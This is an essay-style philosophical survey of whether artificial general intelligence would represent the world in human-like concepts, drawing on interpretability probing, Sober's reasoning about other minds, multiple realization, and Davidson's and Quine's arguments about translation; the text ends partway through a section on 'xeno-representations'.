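# Should We Expect Artificial General Intelligence to Represent the World as Humans Do?

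## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do most human intellectual tasks at least as well as people can. Anyone who wants to predict, instruct or correct such a system has to guess how it understands the world. It might sort the world into dogs, debts, promises and illnesses, much as people do, or into categories that no human language has words for. The question is which of these to assume, and how firmly, before anyone has looked inside the system.

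Two leading AI companies have published what sound like opposite answers. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, published in February 2026, says that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" and that the company would not know how to train an assistant without it. Seven months later, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote of AI in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that "we cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default", or that it would carry those principles into new situations as a person would.

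The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic is describing how assistants behave, which it attributes to the human-like characters that a model learns to simulate from text. It allows that the system doing the simulating "may or may not be human-like in its own right". Pachocki is discussing values and whether they persist when circumstances change. Neither says much about representations, the internal states that stand for things in the world.

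Values and representations are still connected. An order never to hurt a dog protects whatever the system counts as a dog. Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, show that a machine that infers what people want from what they do can get their values systematically wrong if it ignores their concepts. Suppose, to use an invented example, that a man pats small dogs and crosses the road to avoid large ones. A learner whose only relevant category is "dog" will conclude that he is more or less indifferent to dogs, and watching him for longer will not correct the mistake.

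Behaviour is a less reliable guide to how a system represents the world. Two systems that represent a situation differently can act alike for a long time and behave differently only when something unusual happens. So the human-like behaviour that Anthropic describes is evidence about representations, but it needs checking.

### Networks, activations and training

Nearly all the evidence comes from artificial neural networks, especially language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A neural network is a very large calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each unit in one layer affects the units in the next. When someone types in a sentence, a language model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers. Each layer recalculates these lists, mixing in information from the surrounding words, until the last layer produces a probability for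 every possible next word. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they change with each sentence while the weights stay the same. If a network has anything like a passing thought about a dog, researchers would look for it in the activations.

Training sets the weights, usually in two stages, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) lays out for philosophers. In pretraining, the network predicts the next word in text that often runs to trillions of words, mostly written by people. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more probable. Given "To be or not to", a well-trained network puts most of its probability on "be". The pretrained network continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on sample conversations,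 have people or other AI systems rate its replies, and adjust the weights to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Newer systems are also trained with rewards for solving problems, which need not tie a model to anything human in the way that pretraining ties it to what people have written.

### When an internal state represents something

Machine-learning researchers use the word "representation" for almost any activity inside a network. On the most permissive usage described in *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a state represents whatever it reliably varies with, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. If that were enough, every network that responded to dogs at all would represent dogs, and there would be little left to ask. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed a stricter test in 2023, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations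 in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) restates. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong.

Carrying information has an exact meaning. Write H(X) for the entropy of X, a measure of how uncertain its value is, and H(X|Y) for the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. The information that the two share is

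I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

and Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks only that it be greater than zero. If half the pictures in a collection show dogs, there is one bit of uncertainty about each picture. A state that matches the truth nine times in ten, for dogs and non-dogs alike, leaves about 0.47 bits of it and so carries about 0.53.

Carrying information is too weak a condition for representation, so use matters too. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets but also about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it. Somebody who mops up spilled milk with the map is using it, but not using what it shows. The map represents the streets for its owner because the owner's route depends on how they are drawn on the map.

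Researchers can run the corresponding tests on a network, which Millière and Buckner illustrate with subject-verb agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are", since the subject is plural. Researchers first train a small separate program, called a probe, to classify the subject as singular or plural from the model's activations alone. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information. Next, researchers erase the information and check whether the model starts getting its verbs wrong. Finally, they check whether the probe finds the wrong grammatical number in the activations when the model picks a wrong verb, and whether correcting the activations corrects the verb. If both are true, there is good reason to think that the model had misrepresented the subject.

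The last step assumes that the state was supposed to be about grammatical number, but it is hard to say what a state is supposed to be about. A state in an animal or a machine might switch on whenever a horse is in view and, on dark nights, for cows too. The natural reading is that the state means "horse" and is mistaken when it switches on for cows. But its causes fit equally well with a reading on which it means "horse or cow on a dark night" and is never mistaken. Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known form in 1984. Philosophers call it the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement whose parts are joined by "or".

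One proposed solution is to count only what sets the state off in good conditions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that the state might then mean "horse in good light". Even in good light, a horse affects the brain by way of an image on the retina, so the causes alone give no reason to say the state means the horse rather than the image. Another proposal appeals to function. People often see faces in electrical sockets, and Baker and colleagues note that this response counts as an error if the function of the brain's face detector is to pick out other people. Evolution could give a detector such a function, and training might do the same for a network. None of the proposed solutions is generally accepted.

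The problem matters in practice when we compare minds. "Horse" and "horse or cow on a dark night" apply to the same things in daylight, so a researcher who tests a network only in daylight cannot tell which of them it has learned. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, find the same limit in the usual measures of similarity between networks, which can show that two networks arrange their inputs alike but not what either one represents.

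### Whether language models qualify

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein make a detailed case that language models represent the world. They collect five conditions from rival theories of representation and argue that language models meet them all. A system's internal states must carry information about the world, cause the system's behaviour, support something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and have acquired their role through a process of selection.

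Much of the argument depends on Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce legal moves, and probes could read from its activations whether each of the sixty-four squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers edited the activations to flip a square, the model's next moves changed to suit the altered board. Memorized games cannot explain this. The researchers also left out of the training data every game that began with one particular first move out of the four possible, and the model played those games just as well.

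For structure, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that even in a text-only model, the distances between internal states for colour words match, to a degree, the distances people judge to lie between the colours. For selection, they liken training to evolution, since both keep what works. They see no reason why it should matter that mutations are random and changes to weights are not. They conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models act steadily enough to have beliefs and desires.

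One objection is that these models learn from text. Predicting words rewards keeping track of words, so perhaps the relevant states are about the word "dog" and never about dogs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that dogs are among the causes of what people write about dogs, and that keeping track of the world is a good way to predict text about it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) holds that a defence of theories based on matching structure must also answer this objection. But many models now take in images too, so the dispute is unlikely to settle the question for an AGI.

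The objection most relevant to human-likeness is that researchers may be projecting their own concepts onto the model. A researcher has to decide beforehand what a probe should look for, and chooses from the concepts they already have. Friedman and Duede (2026) raise this objection in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, where they criticize Goldstein and Levinstein by name. They note that even with Othello-GPT, probing for black and white squares gives very different results from probing in terms of whose turn it is. A probe that seems to find the concept "true" might be tracking "widely believed by experts", because the two labels apply to nearly the same sentences. Levinstein himself, with Daniel Herrmann, found that probes for truth did worse than chance on the negations of the statements they were trained on.

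The Othello result, in which editing the activations had the effect the researchers predicted, still stands. But on its own, a successful probe for a human concept shows only that the information is present, not that the model divides things up as humans do. Friedman and Duede recommend that researchers watch how a model behaves across many settings before crediting it with a belief.

### Four ways to be human-like

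Suppose a network has concepts, meaning representations that group things together and that the network can reuse across many thoughts and tasks. Calling one of these concepts, such as "dog", human-like can still mean four different things.

1. Same categories: the system counts as dogs the animals that people count as dogs, dachshunds included, and leaves out wolves and foxes.
2. Same similarity judgements: it treats a dog as more like a wolf than like a goldfish, and more like a goldfish than like a teapot.
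3. Same method of computing: it arrives at "dog" by the kind of steps that people go through.
4. Same behaviour in unfamiliar cases: given a robot dog, or a breed that nobody had bred when its training ended, it responds as people would.

A machine can match people in one of these respects without matching them in the others. Suppose a machine outputs 1 for every dog and 0 for everything else, without error. It has the human category but almost none of the human similarities, because for this machine a wolf is no closer to a poodle than a teapot is. Another machine might arrange all the animals as people do but draw its line around dogs and wolves together. A third might identify dogs by sequencing their DNA. It would agree with a vet about every animal in the clinic, though vets don't recognise dogs that way. The difference would show if someone gave it a drop of dog's blood, which it would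 classify as a dog, or a child's drawing of a dog, which it could not classify.

People also disagree about borderline cases, such as a cross between a wolf and a husky. Since there is often no single human answer for a machine to match, the fair standard is whether its answer falls within the range of answers people give.

The same network could be human-like in one sense and alien in another, and which sense matters depends on the purpose. Shared categories are enough for searching a photo collection. Pachocki's worry is closest to the fourth sense, as is the claim in the talk abstract *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system.

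### What a default expectation is

A default expectation is what one should believe about a system's representations when one knows how its makers built it but hasn't yet examined it. Similarly, a doctor listening to a new patient's heart starts on the left side of the chest, because nearly everybody's heart points that way, and tries the other side if the sounds are faint. It is reasonable to start with such a belief and to give it up if the evidence goes against it. Default expectations can also vary in strength, so one can strongly expect a system to share human categories but only weakly expect it to share human methods.

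Millière and Buckner divide the evidence about language models into two kinds. The first concerns the untrained model's design, its training data and the task it will learn from. The second comes from studying the trained model's behaviour and inner workings. A default expectation rests on the first kind, and the second can overturn it. They also warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to reason that because developers trained a model to predict words, predicting words is all it does.

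Anthropic uses "default" slightly differently, to mean what training produces unless somebody works against it. If the company is right, that is a reason to expect human-like behaviour from assistants that developers train in the same way. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends another starting point. It argues that the everyday habit of crediting chatbots with knowledge and beliefs gives some support for doing so, though further evidence can defeat that support. But this support comes from dealing with a model, and a default expectation has to be in place before then.

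Consciousness is a separate question, and the same work gives reason for more caution about it. Yetman's standard examples of representation are unconscious, such as the internal maps animals use to find their way. A machine could represent dogs just as people do and experience nothing, and a conscious machine might sort the world in ways that no person would recognise. Goals are also a separate question, though less completely so, because Rane and colleagues argue that a machine cannot reliably share human values without sharing human concepts. But a machine could have those concepts without sharing the values, just as a swindler shares his victims' concept of trust and uses it to deceive them.

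## When one mind may be presumed to resemble another

Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, asks why it is sensible to generalize to other people from some facts about oneself but not from others. A woman who drinks because she is thirsty assumes that other people drink for the same reason, and she is right, though she has never observed anyone else's mind. If she owned a purple bow tie and assumed that everyone else did too, she would be wrong.

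Philosophers used to object that inferring other minds from one's own relies on a sample of one. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, replies that sample size matters less than whether the cases are connected. A green ball drawn from one urn is weak evidence about a second urn if the same person filled both from one barrel, but even a thousand draws are no evidence if nothing connects the urns. So anyone who expects, before examining an AGI, that it will think in human concepts has to identify a connection between human minds and the machine.

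### Shared ancestry

Among animals, common descent is a reason to presume that minds are alike. Suppose that humans and chimpanzees behave alike in some situation, and that an inner mechanism, M, produces the behaviour in humans. Chimpanzees might also have M, or they might have a different mechanism, A, that produces the same behaviour. If both species inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor, M could have evolved once, before the lineages split, and passed down to both. For humans to have M and chimpanzees A, at least two evolutionary changes must have occurred. Biologists generally prefer the history that needs fewer changes, and the primatologist Frans de Waal used this reasoning to defend attributing human-like minds to apes.

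Sober backs the preference with probabilities. Writing P(X | Y) for the probability of X given Y, he derives

P(humans have M | chimpanzees have M) > P(humans have M | chimpanzees have A)

from three assumptions. A descendant is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it, no outcome is certain or impossible, and the two lineages change independently after they split.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Let the common ancestor be equally likely to have had M or A. Let each lineage keep what it inherited with probability 0.9 and switch to the other mechanism with probability 0.1. For someone who knows nothing about either species, the chance that chimpanzees have M is 0.5. Both species have M if the ancestor had it and both kept it, or if the ancestor had A and both switched:

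0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

Humans have M with probability 0.5. If we learn that humans do have it, the probability that chimpanzees also have it rises to 0.41 ÷ 0.5, or 0.82. For a more distant relative, with more time for switching, the probability of keeping the inherited mechanism might be only 0.7, and the same calculation gives 0.58. If the behaviour arose separately in the two lineages, the human case is no evidence, and the probability stays at 0.5. Some ants raid other colonies and put the young they capture to work, which biologists call slave-making. Since this behaviour arose separately in ants and humans, Sober sees no reason to think that the causes of human slavery are at work in ants.

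The argument shows only that humans having M raises the probability that chimpanzees have it, and that probability may still be low. If the ancestor had a 5 per cent chance of having M, the same method raises the probability for chimpanzees from 14 per cent to about 36 per cent. In *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (2018), Sober makes this objection to de Waal, who had concluded that the human-like hypothesis was more probable.

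The support also disappears if researchers find that humans and the other species produce the behaviour with different neural machinery. "Same mechanism" and "different mechanism" then require equally many evolutionary changes, so common descent no longer favours either. This makes the argument harder to extend to computers.

### Whether training can stand in for ancestry

Sober doubted that this presumption could be extended to computers. He wrote that people share no ancestors with computers and build them to produce certain behaviours. If a machine plays competent chess, that is arguably no reason to think it plays as people do. He was writing in 2000, before anyone had trained machines on trillions of words of human writing.

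But the argument in the same paper could also apply to such machines, because Sober allows connections other than descent. Children are more likely to speak Korean if their parents do, though no gene is responsible, and students of the same teacher resemble each other without being related. A language model has learned from human writers in roughly this way, and Anthropic explicitly compares this to descent, likening a model's personas (the characters it can simulate) to inherited limb bones.

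Whether the comparison holds depends on a version of Sober's assumption about ancestors and descendants, namely that a model is more likely to have a given concept if the people who wrote its training text had it. This is true of many concepts. People who counted whales as fish would write different sentences about whales, and a model trained on those sentences would have to predict them. But text cannot pass on a concept or method that makes no difference to what people write. People can recognise their mother's face at a glance, for example, but their writing doesn't explain how, because they don't know. So training on text gives a fairly good reason to expect a model to share human categories and similarity judgements, but a much weaker reason to expect it to share human methods of computing.

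The support also weakens if later training changes what the model learned from text, just as it does in the example when the lineages switch more often. An AGI trained mainly by reward, with little human writing, would be more like Sober's chess computer.

A computer chip differs from a brain in thousands of ways, and it is not obvious which of these differences matter. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) raises this point about consciousness. People think insects are much less likely to be conscious than mammals, although both are made of living cells, so shared biology cannot be the whole test. Anyone who relies on biology has to specify which biological features count.

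### The same function in different materials

Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that different physical systems can have the same kind of mental state, which philosophers call multiple realization. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, yet their nervous systems differ greatly, so pain is unlikely to be one particular physical state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, defenders of the argument went on to identify mental states by what they do, as one identifies a mousetrap by whether it catches mice.

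If Putnam was right, being made of silicon does not prevent a machine from having human concepts. But his argument gives no reason to expect a machine to have human concepts rather than others. It also allows a machine to do what people do in a different way, so a machine could be human-like in its behavior without being human-like in how it produces that behavior.

Putnam's critics reply that real tasks leave few workable designs. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that Putnam's followers compared minds and brains at different levels of detail. They described pain so loosely that a person and an octopus could share it, and described brains so finely that hardly any two creatures could match. When minds and brains are described at the same level of detail, the supposed mismatch disappears. Bechtel and Mundale also pointed out that neuroscientists have learned much about human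 vision by studying other species, which would be hard to explain if each species had its own way of seeing.

Lawrence Shapiro added a dilemma about corkscrews. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one pull corks in the same way, because the metal makes no difference to the pulling. Two devices that do pull corks in different ways have little else in common. In a 2016 book, Shapiro and Thomas Polger put the burden of proof on anyone who claims to have found multiple realization.

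In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) argues from biology that brain cells do more than the simple switches philosophers tend to imagine, which a chip could replace one at a time. Brain cells also respond to diffusing gases, blood flow and the activity of the supporting cells around them. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. A part that does many jobs at once has fewer possible substitutes, because a substitute would have to do all of them.

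Not everyone accepts that the options are so few. Weiskopf (2020) compares early vision across species and finds mechanisms that perform the same functions but are distinct even by the critics' standards.

If the critics are right that only something very like a brain can do everything a brain does, then an AGI running on a computer without the brain's chemistry probably isn't doing all of it. Their argument therefore gives reason to expect likeness only where the machine's job is the same as ours. That is most plausible for narrow abilities, such as recognising objects in photographs. Cao is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about building the same ability in other materials in these cases, since fewer properties of the brain matter. So an AGI's ability to do human work is some reason to expect likeness in what the work requires, but very little reason to expect a whole human way of thinking.

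### The space of possible minds

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of danger from advanced AI, asked readers to picture all possible minds, with human minds as a tiny dot among them. He argued that people seem very different from one another only because they have so little else to compare themselves with. People share a brain design, while two artificial minds might have less in common with each other than a person has with a garden plant.

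He pointed out that a trillion bits could specify up to two to the power of a trillion different minds, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. It is therefore very risky to claim that every intelligent being must value honesty or have a concept of a dog.

The argument that most possible minds are alien is a convincing reply to people who think that intelligence alone guarantees human concepts. It is much weaker evidence about any particular AGI, because what is possible is a poor guide to what is likely. Nearly every possible sequence of a million letters is gibberish, yet nearly every book in a library makes sense because of how people produce books. Concluding that a particular AGI will probably be alien requires assuming that building an AI is something like picking a possible mind at random.

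Suppose a network learns to pick out dogs from the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about each animal. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers, and someone labels 1,000 of them. For the 24 sets left unlabelled, any combination of labels is possible, so 2 to the power of 24 rules, or about 16.8 million, fit all the labelled examples. For any unlabelled set, exactly half of those rules classify the animal as a dog. If training chose among the rules at random, the network would do no better than a coin toss on the unlabelled sets. Real networks do far better than that on new examples like those they trained on, so training must strongly favour some rules over others.

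A common explanation is that training favours simple rules, but a rule that is simple for a network may be one that no person would use. Two rules that classify ordinary animals the same way can also classify a robot dog differently. We can therefore infer little from the number of possible alternatives about whether an AGI will have human concepts. That depends on which alternatives a given kind of training tends to produce.

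### Reference points for forecasting

People who forecast AI have to choose what to compare it with. Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, recommends using several reference points, or "anchors". Current AI systems are the obvious one, but larger systems can acquire abilities that earlier ones gave no sign of. Humans are another, since future systems will probably gain abilities that people have and machines still lack. Steinhardt adds the ideal optimizer, an imaginary system that pursues its objective perfectly. Considering what it would do may reveal dangers that the other comparisons miss, though this comparison ignores nearly everything researchers know about real networks.

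In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt gives each reference point a rough weight. Current systems get 4, and thought experiments, including the ideal optimizer, get 2. Humans get 0.3, less than 3 per cent of a total that also includes reference points such as complex systems and evolution. He weights humans so low mainly because they are a single example, and he trusts broad classes of example more. He also suspects that people think of human behaviour without being encouraged to.

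Sober's urns suggest that this reason is incomplete, because a single example can be strong evidence about another case if something connects the two. Training on human writing is such a connection. The weight given to the human example should therefore depend on the system and on what one wants to predict about it. It should be higher for the categories of a language model than for the strategies of a program that learned by playing against itself. Steinhardt partly allows for this, since he says that the weights he would actually use vary with the question.

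One commenter on his posts thought that humans deserved much more weight, arguing that people who expected AI to resemble humans had predicted its development better than those who warned against the comparison. The first group had expected that networks loosely modelled on the brain would succeed, that an AGI would need a long education, and that it would share many human limitations. Another commenter cited adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes that people hardly notice but that make a network misjudge them, as a sign that networks work in a way quite unlike human perception.

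The first commenter is right that deep learning succeeded and that it takes a great deal of training. But these predictions were mostly about how to build a capable system, and two systems can both learn slowly from experience and still learn different concepts. The record of these predictions is better evidence that human learning is a useful model for machine learning than that machines will learn the same concepts as humans.

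### Assuming too much and assuming too little

The study of animals shows what can go wrong when we presume too much resemblance between minds, or too little. An essay in the magazine Asterisk reviews this history and relates it to language models. In 1882 the naturalist George Romanes described scorpions that attempted suicide and foxes that sought revenge. Some years later a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, until investigators found that he was reading the faces and posture of his questioners.

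In 1894, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a safeguard that psychologists call Morgan's canon. Under this rule, researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it. Morgan warned that a simple explanation need not be true, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, though many people now take his canon for a preference for simple explanations. According to Sober, Morgan even thought that the simplest hypothesis about animals was that they are just like us, and meant his canon to counteract it.

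This kind of caution can lead researchers to overlook mental traits that animals do have. Behaviourists later ruled out talk of animal minds altogether, and when Jane Goodall reported in 1960 that chimpanzees used sticks to fish for termites, many scientists thought her sentimental. De Waal later coined "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see human-like traits in other animals. Sober observes that Morgan's canon makes researchers less likely to credit an animal with a faculty it lacks but more likely to deny it one it has. Reducing the first kind of mistake is not enough to justify the canon, because it increases the second.

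Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) argue in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* that Morgan's reasoning was better than philosophers have usually allowed. Morgan assumed that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already produces the behaviour, the behaviour is not evidence that a higher faculty would bring any further advantage. Neither assumption clearly holds for a trained network. For example, language models learned to write fluent essays while they still miscounted short lists of letters.

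Because language models talk, it is easy to overestimate how much they resemble us. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare this to seeing a face in a cloud, since fluent, responsive sentences give the impression of a mind like ours whether or not there is evidence for one. Experts do this too. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, searched hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that describing language models in human terms was common and becoming more so. They accept that such terms are often useful, but think the assumptions behind them can lead researchers to overlook alternatives. One such assumption is that a model must reason in ordinary language, as people often seem to.

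Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways of underestimating language models. One is to take a failed test as proof that a model lacks an ability, when something else about the test caused the failure. For example, one team found that people beat language models at keeping track of grammar in sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Animal researchers once made the same mistake with gibbons, which seemed unable to use tools that lay on the ground. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are bad at picking things up from a flat surface. They readily used the tools when these were hung from a branch.

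Researchers may also dismiss a model's success because the model works differently from a person, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. A model that adds numbers by a method no human uses can still add, as long as the method works for any numbers. If the model only looked up sums it had memorized, it could not add new numbers, and it would be fair to say that it doesn't know how to add.

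Millière and Rathkopf expect the objection that human thought is the only sensible standard for systems trained on human data. They agree that researchers should start from that standard, and probably have no alternative, but warn against assuming that a system must resemble humans to have an ability. On this approach, a researcher who wants to know whether a model has a concept of number first looks for the human concept, but the model may have a different one if that concept is missing.

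## Whether a mind could have concepts that humans cannot translate

If a model lacks the human concept of number, what it uses instead might be easy to describe, or it might be impossible to express in any human language. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that it makes no sense to suppose that all of a mind's concepts could be impossible for us to express. If he was right, we can presume that any AGI with beliefs shares some concepts with humans, however it was trained.

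### Interpretation and agreement

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued against the view that people or cultures can have systems of concepts so different that nothing in one has a counterpart in the other. He noted an oddity in the usual examples, such as the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf's claim that Hopi, a Native American language, could not be matched up with English. Whorf supported this claim by explaining in English what Hopi sentences meant.

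The argument's first premise is that two groups have different conceptual schemes only if nobody can translate one group's language into the other's. To claim that something could be a language even if we could translate no significant part of it, we would need a way of recognising a language that didn't depend on translating it.

One suggestion is that a language is whatever organises the world. Organising something, such as a closet, means arranging the things in it. Anyone who claims that aliens organise the world differently must therefore be able to say which things they arrange, and in doing so credits the aliens with some of our concepts.

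Another is that a language is whatever fits the evidence. Davidson replies that a theory which fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory, so the alien scheme would have to be largely true and yet untranslatable. He doubts that we understand "true" when we apply it to sentences we cannot translate. The logician Alfred Tarski had proposed that a theory of truth for a language must yield, for every sentence, a statement like this one:

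"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The left side names a German sentence and the right side translates it. Without a translation there is nothing to write on the right.

The rest of the argument concerns how we understand anyone. To work out what a stranger's words mean, we need to know roughly what she believes, but to find out what she believes, we need to understand her words. Suppose a friend sees a ketch sail past and calls it a "yawl", a similar boat whose smaller mast is further back. He may have misjudged the mast's position, but if his eyesight is good and his view is clear, it is more likely that he uses the word differently. We conclude this by assuming that he is right about most things, and we have to start with the same assumption when we interpret a complete stranger. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, though Davidson thought we had no choice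 about it. If our translation makes a speaker wrong about nearly everything, we have good reason to think the translation is bad.

Donald Davidson concluded that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from ours. He did not conclude that all speakers share one conceptual scheme, because he thought that if we cannot make sense of schemes being different, we cannot make sense of their being the same either.

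### What the argument leaves open

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel objected to the argument's step from what we could recognise to what could exist. Some people never develop beyond the mental age of nine and cannot understand general relativity. If everyone were like that, relativity would still be true, and a cleverer species could still understand it. Likewise, some other mind may understand things that the rest of us cannot.

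Nagel's better-known example, from a 1974 paper, is the bat. Bats find their way by listening to echoes, and he argued that a person could learn everything about a bat's body and brain without learning what this is like for the bat. The example threatens translation less than it seems to, because a zoologist can still translate what a state in the bat's brain represents, such as a moth two metres ahead. The zoologist cannot convey the bat's experience, but that is separate from what the state represents.

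Partial failures of translation are the more serious possibility for AI. Davidson accepts that they happen, and that one language may have a word that no expression in another matches. When such a gap is local enough, we can make sense of it because we have translated what surrounds it. He objects only that nothing forces us to attribute the gap to different concepts rather than different beliefs.

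Davidson also considers whether small gaps in translation could add up to a language we cannot translate. Suppose we can translate the language of Saturn, and Saturnians can translate the language of Pluto, but we cannot translate Plutonian. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating at all. The same problem would arise if people relied on one AI system to explain the concepts of a more advanced one. They could at least check whether the explanations helped them predict what the advanced system did, though accurate predictions would not prove that the explanations were complete.

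A language model writes fluent English, and much of what it writes is true, so it easily meets Davidson's requirement that a speaker mostly agree with us. But his evidence consists of sentences that a speaker accepts, which leaves out a model's activations. A model could agree with us about nearly everything it can put into words while relying on distinctions that it never expresses.

### Quine's rabbit

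W. V. O. Quine, from whom Davidson took much of his method, thought that even a successful translation leaves open what a word refers to. In a 1960 book he imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has studied. They say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is in view, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and "gavagai" could mean either of those instead.

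The linguist might point to an ear and then a foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai. But he must first translate the speakers' word for "same". If he takes it to mean "belongs to the same animal as", the answer "yes" fits "rabbit part" as well as it fits "rabbit". Quine argued that whole systems of translation could conflict and still fit everything the speakers would ever say or do. He called this the indeterminacy of translation, and thought no further fact made one system the right one.

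Quine's argument about translation goes further than the case of the state that responds to horses and, on dark nights, to cows. Testing a network on dark nights would show whether its category is "horse" or "horse or cow on a dark night", but every picture of a rabbit also contains rabbit parts. A probe that finds "rabbit" in a network's activations therefore finds "rabbit part" just as well. Unlike the linguist in Quine's example, researchers can alter the internal states and watch the results. They might find a mechanism that counts, and check whether it counts one or several when a single rabbit is in view. Quine would point out that they must first decide what the mechanism is counting.

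If two translations fit everything an AGI would do in every possible situation, they give the same predictions, so someone who only wants to predict the AGI need not choose between them. A translation that fits only what researchers have seen so far is more dangerous, because it may fail in new situations. Quine also remarked, in a passage Davidson quotes, that translators are "bound to adapt any alien pattern to our own". Researchers who describe a network in human terms may be doing the same.

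### Comparing positions in different networks

The philosopher Paul Churchland suggested another way to compare concepts. In a network with two units, every activation is a pair of numbers, which we can plot as a point on a sheet of paper. In a network with a thousand units, every activation is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Pictures of dogs produce points in one region of this space and pictures of teapots produce points in another. Churchland proposed that a concept's content is its position in the space.

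Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that different networks have different dimensions. If one network has two units and another has three, no position in the first is the same as any position in the second. Even when two networks have the same number of units, the first unit in one need not play the same role as the first unit in the other. One could pair up the dimensions by what they represent, but that would assume what the theory was supposed to establish. Neuroscientists have a practical version of this problem. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) describes it as defining the correspondence between a model's units and the channels of brain-activity data.

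Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied in 2000 that researchers don't need to pair up the dimensions. They can show both networks the same items, measure the distances between the resulting activations within each network, and compare those distances. Suppose network A has two units and gives (0, 0) for a picture of a dog, (0, 5) for a wolf and (12, 0) for a teapot. Network B has three units and gives (0, 0, 24), (5, 10, 34) and (24, 12, 0) for the same pictures. The two sets of numbers look unrelated. The distance between two points is the square root of the summed squares of their differences, so the dog and the wolf are √(5² + 10² + 10²) = 15 apart in network B. The other distances are calculated the same way.

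| Network A | Dog | Wolf | Teapot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Wolf | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| Teapot | 12 | 13 | 0 |

| Network B | Dog | Wolf | Teapot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 15 | 36 |
| Wolf | 15 | 0 | 39 |
| Teapot | 36 | 39 | 0 |

Every distance in B is three times the corresponding distance in A, so the two networks arrange the three things in the same shape. Laakso and Cottrell made this comparison on networks they had trained to sort colours. The distances largely agreed, even though the networks had different numbers of units and received the colours in different numerical codes.

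This answers the objection about dimensions, but it does not establish that a concept's content is its position relative to other concepts. A third network that had never seen an animal might place a cup, a mug and the moon at distances of 5, 12 and 13 from one another, and its table would match A's perfectly. We can say that A and B agree about dogs only because we showed both of them the same dog. Comparisons of this kind are now common in neuroscience, where there are many rival measures, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that researchers who rely on them can draw wrong conclusions about how the systems work.

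Still, the method supplies the common system that Davidson thought was required to plot different points of view and talk about them. This system is based on shared items instead of shared dimensions. The method can also reveal an unfamiliar distinction before anyone has a name for it. If a network consistently placed some poodles far from others, and people could see no difference between the two groups, researchers would know that the network was distinguishing them by something.

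### More distinctions than descriptions

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines a "xeno-representation" as a distinction that a model uses but for which humans have no adequate concept. Its case for taking this possibility seriously begins with a counting argument. Any set of a network's possible internal states defines a possible distinction between the states in the set and the rest, so a network with N possible states has 2^N possible distinctions.

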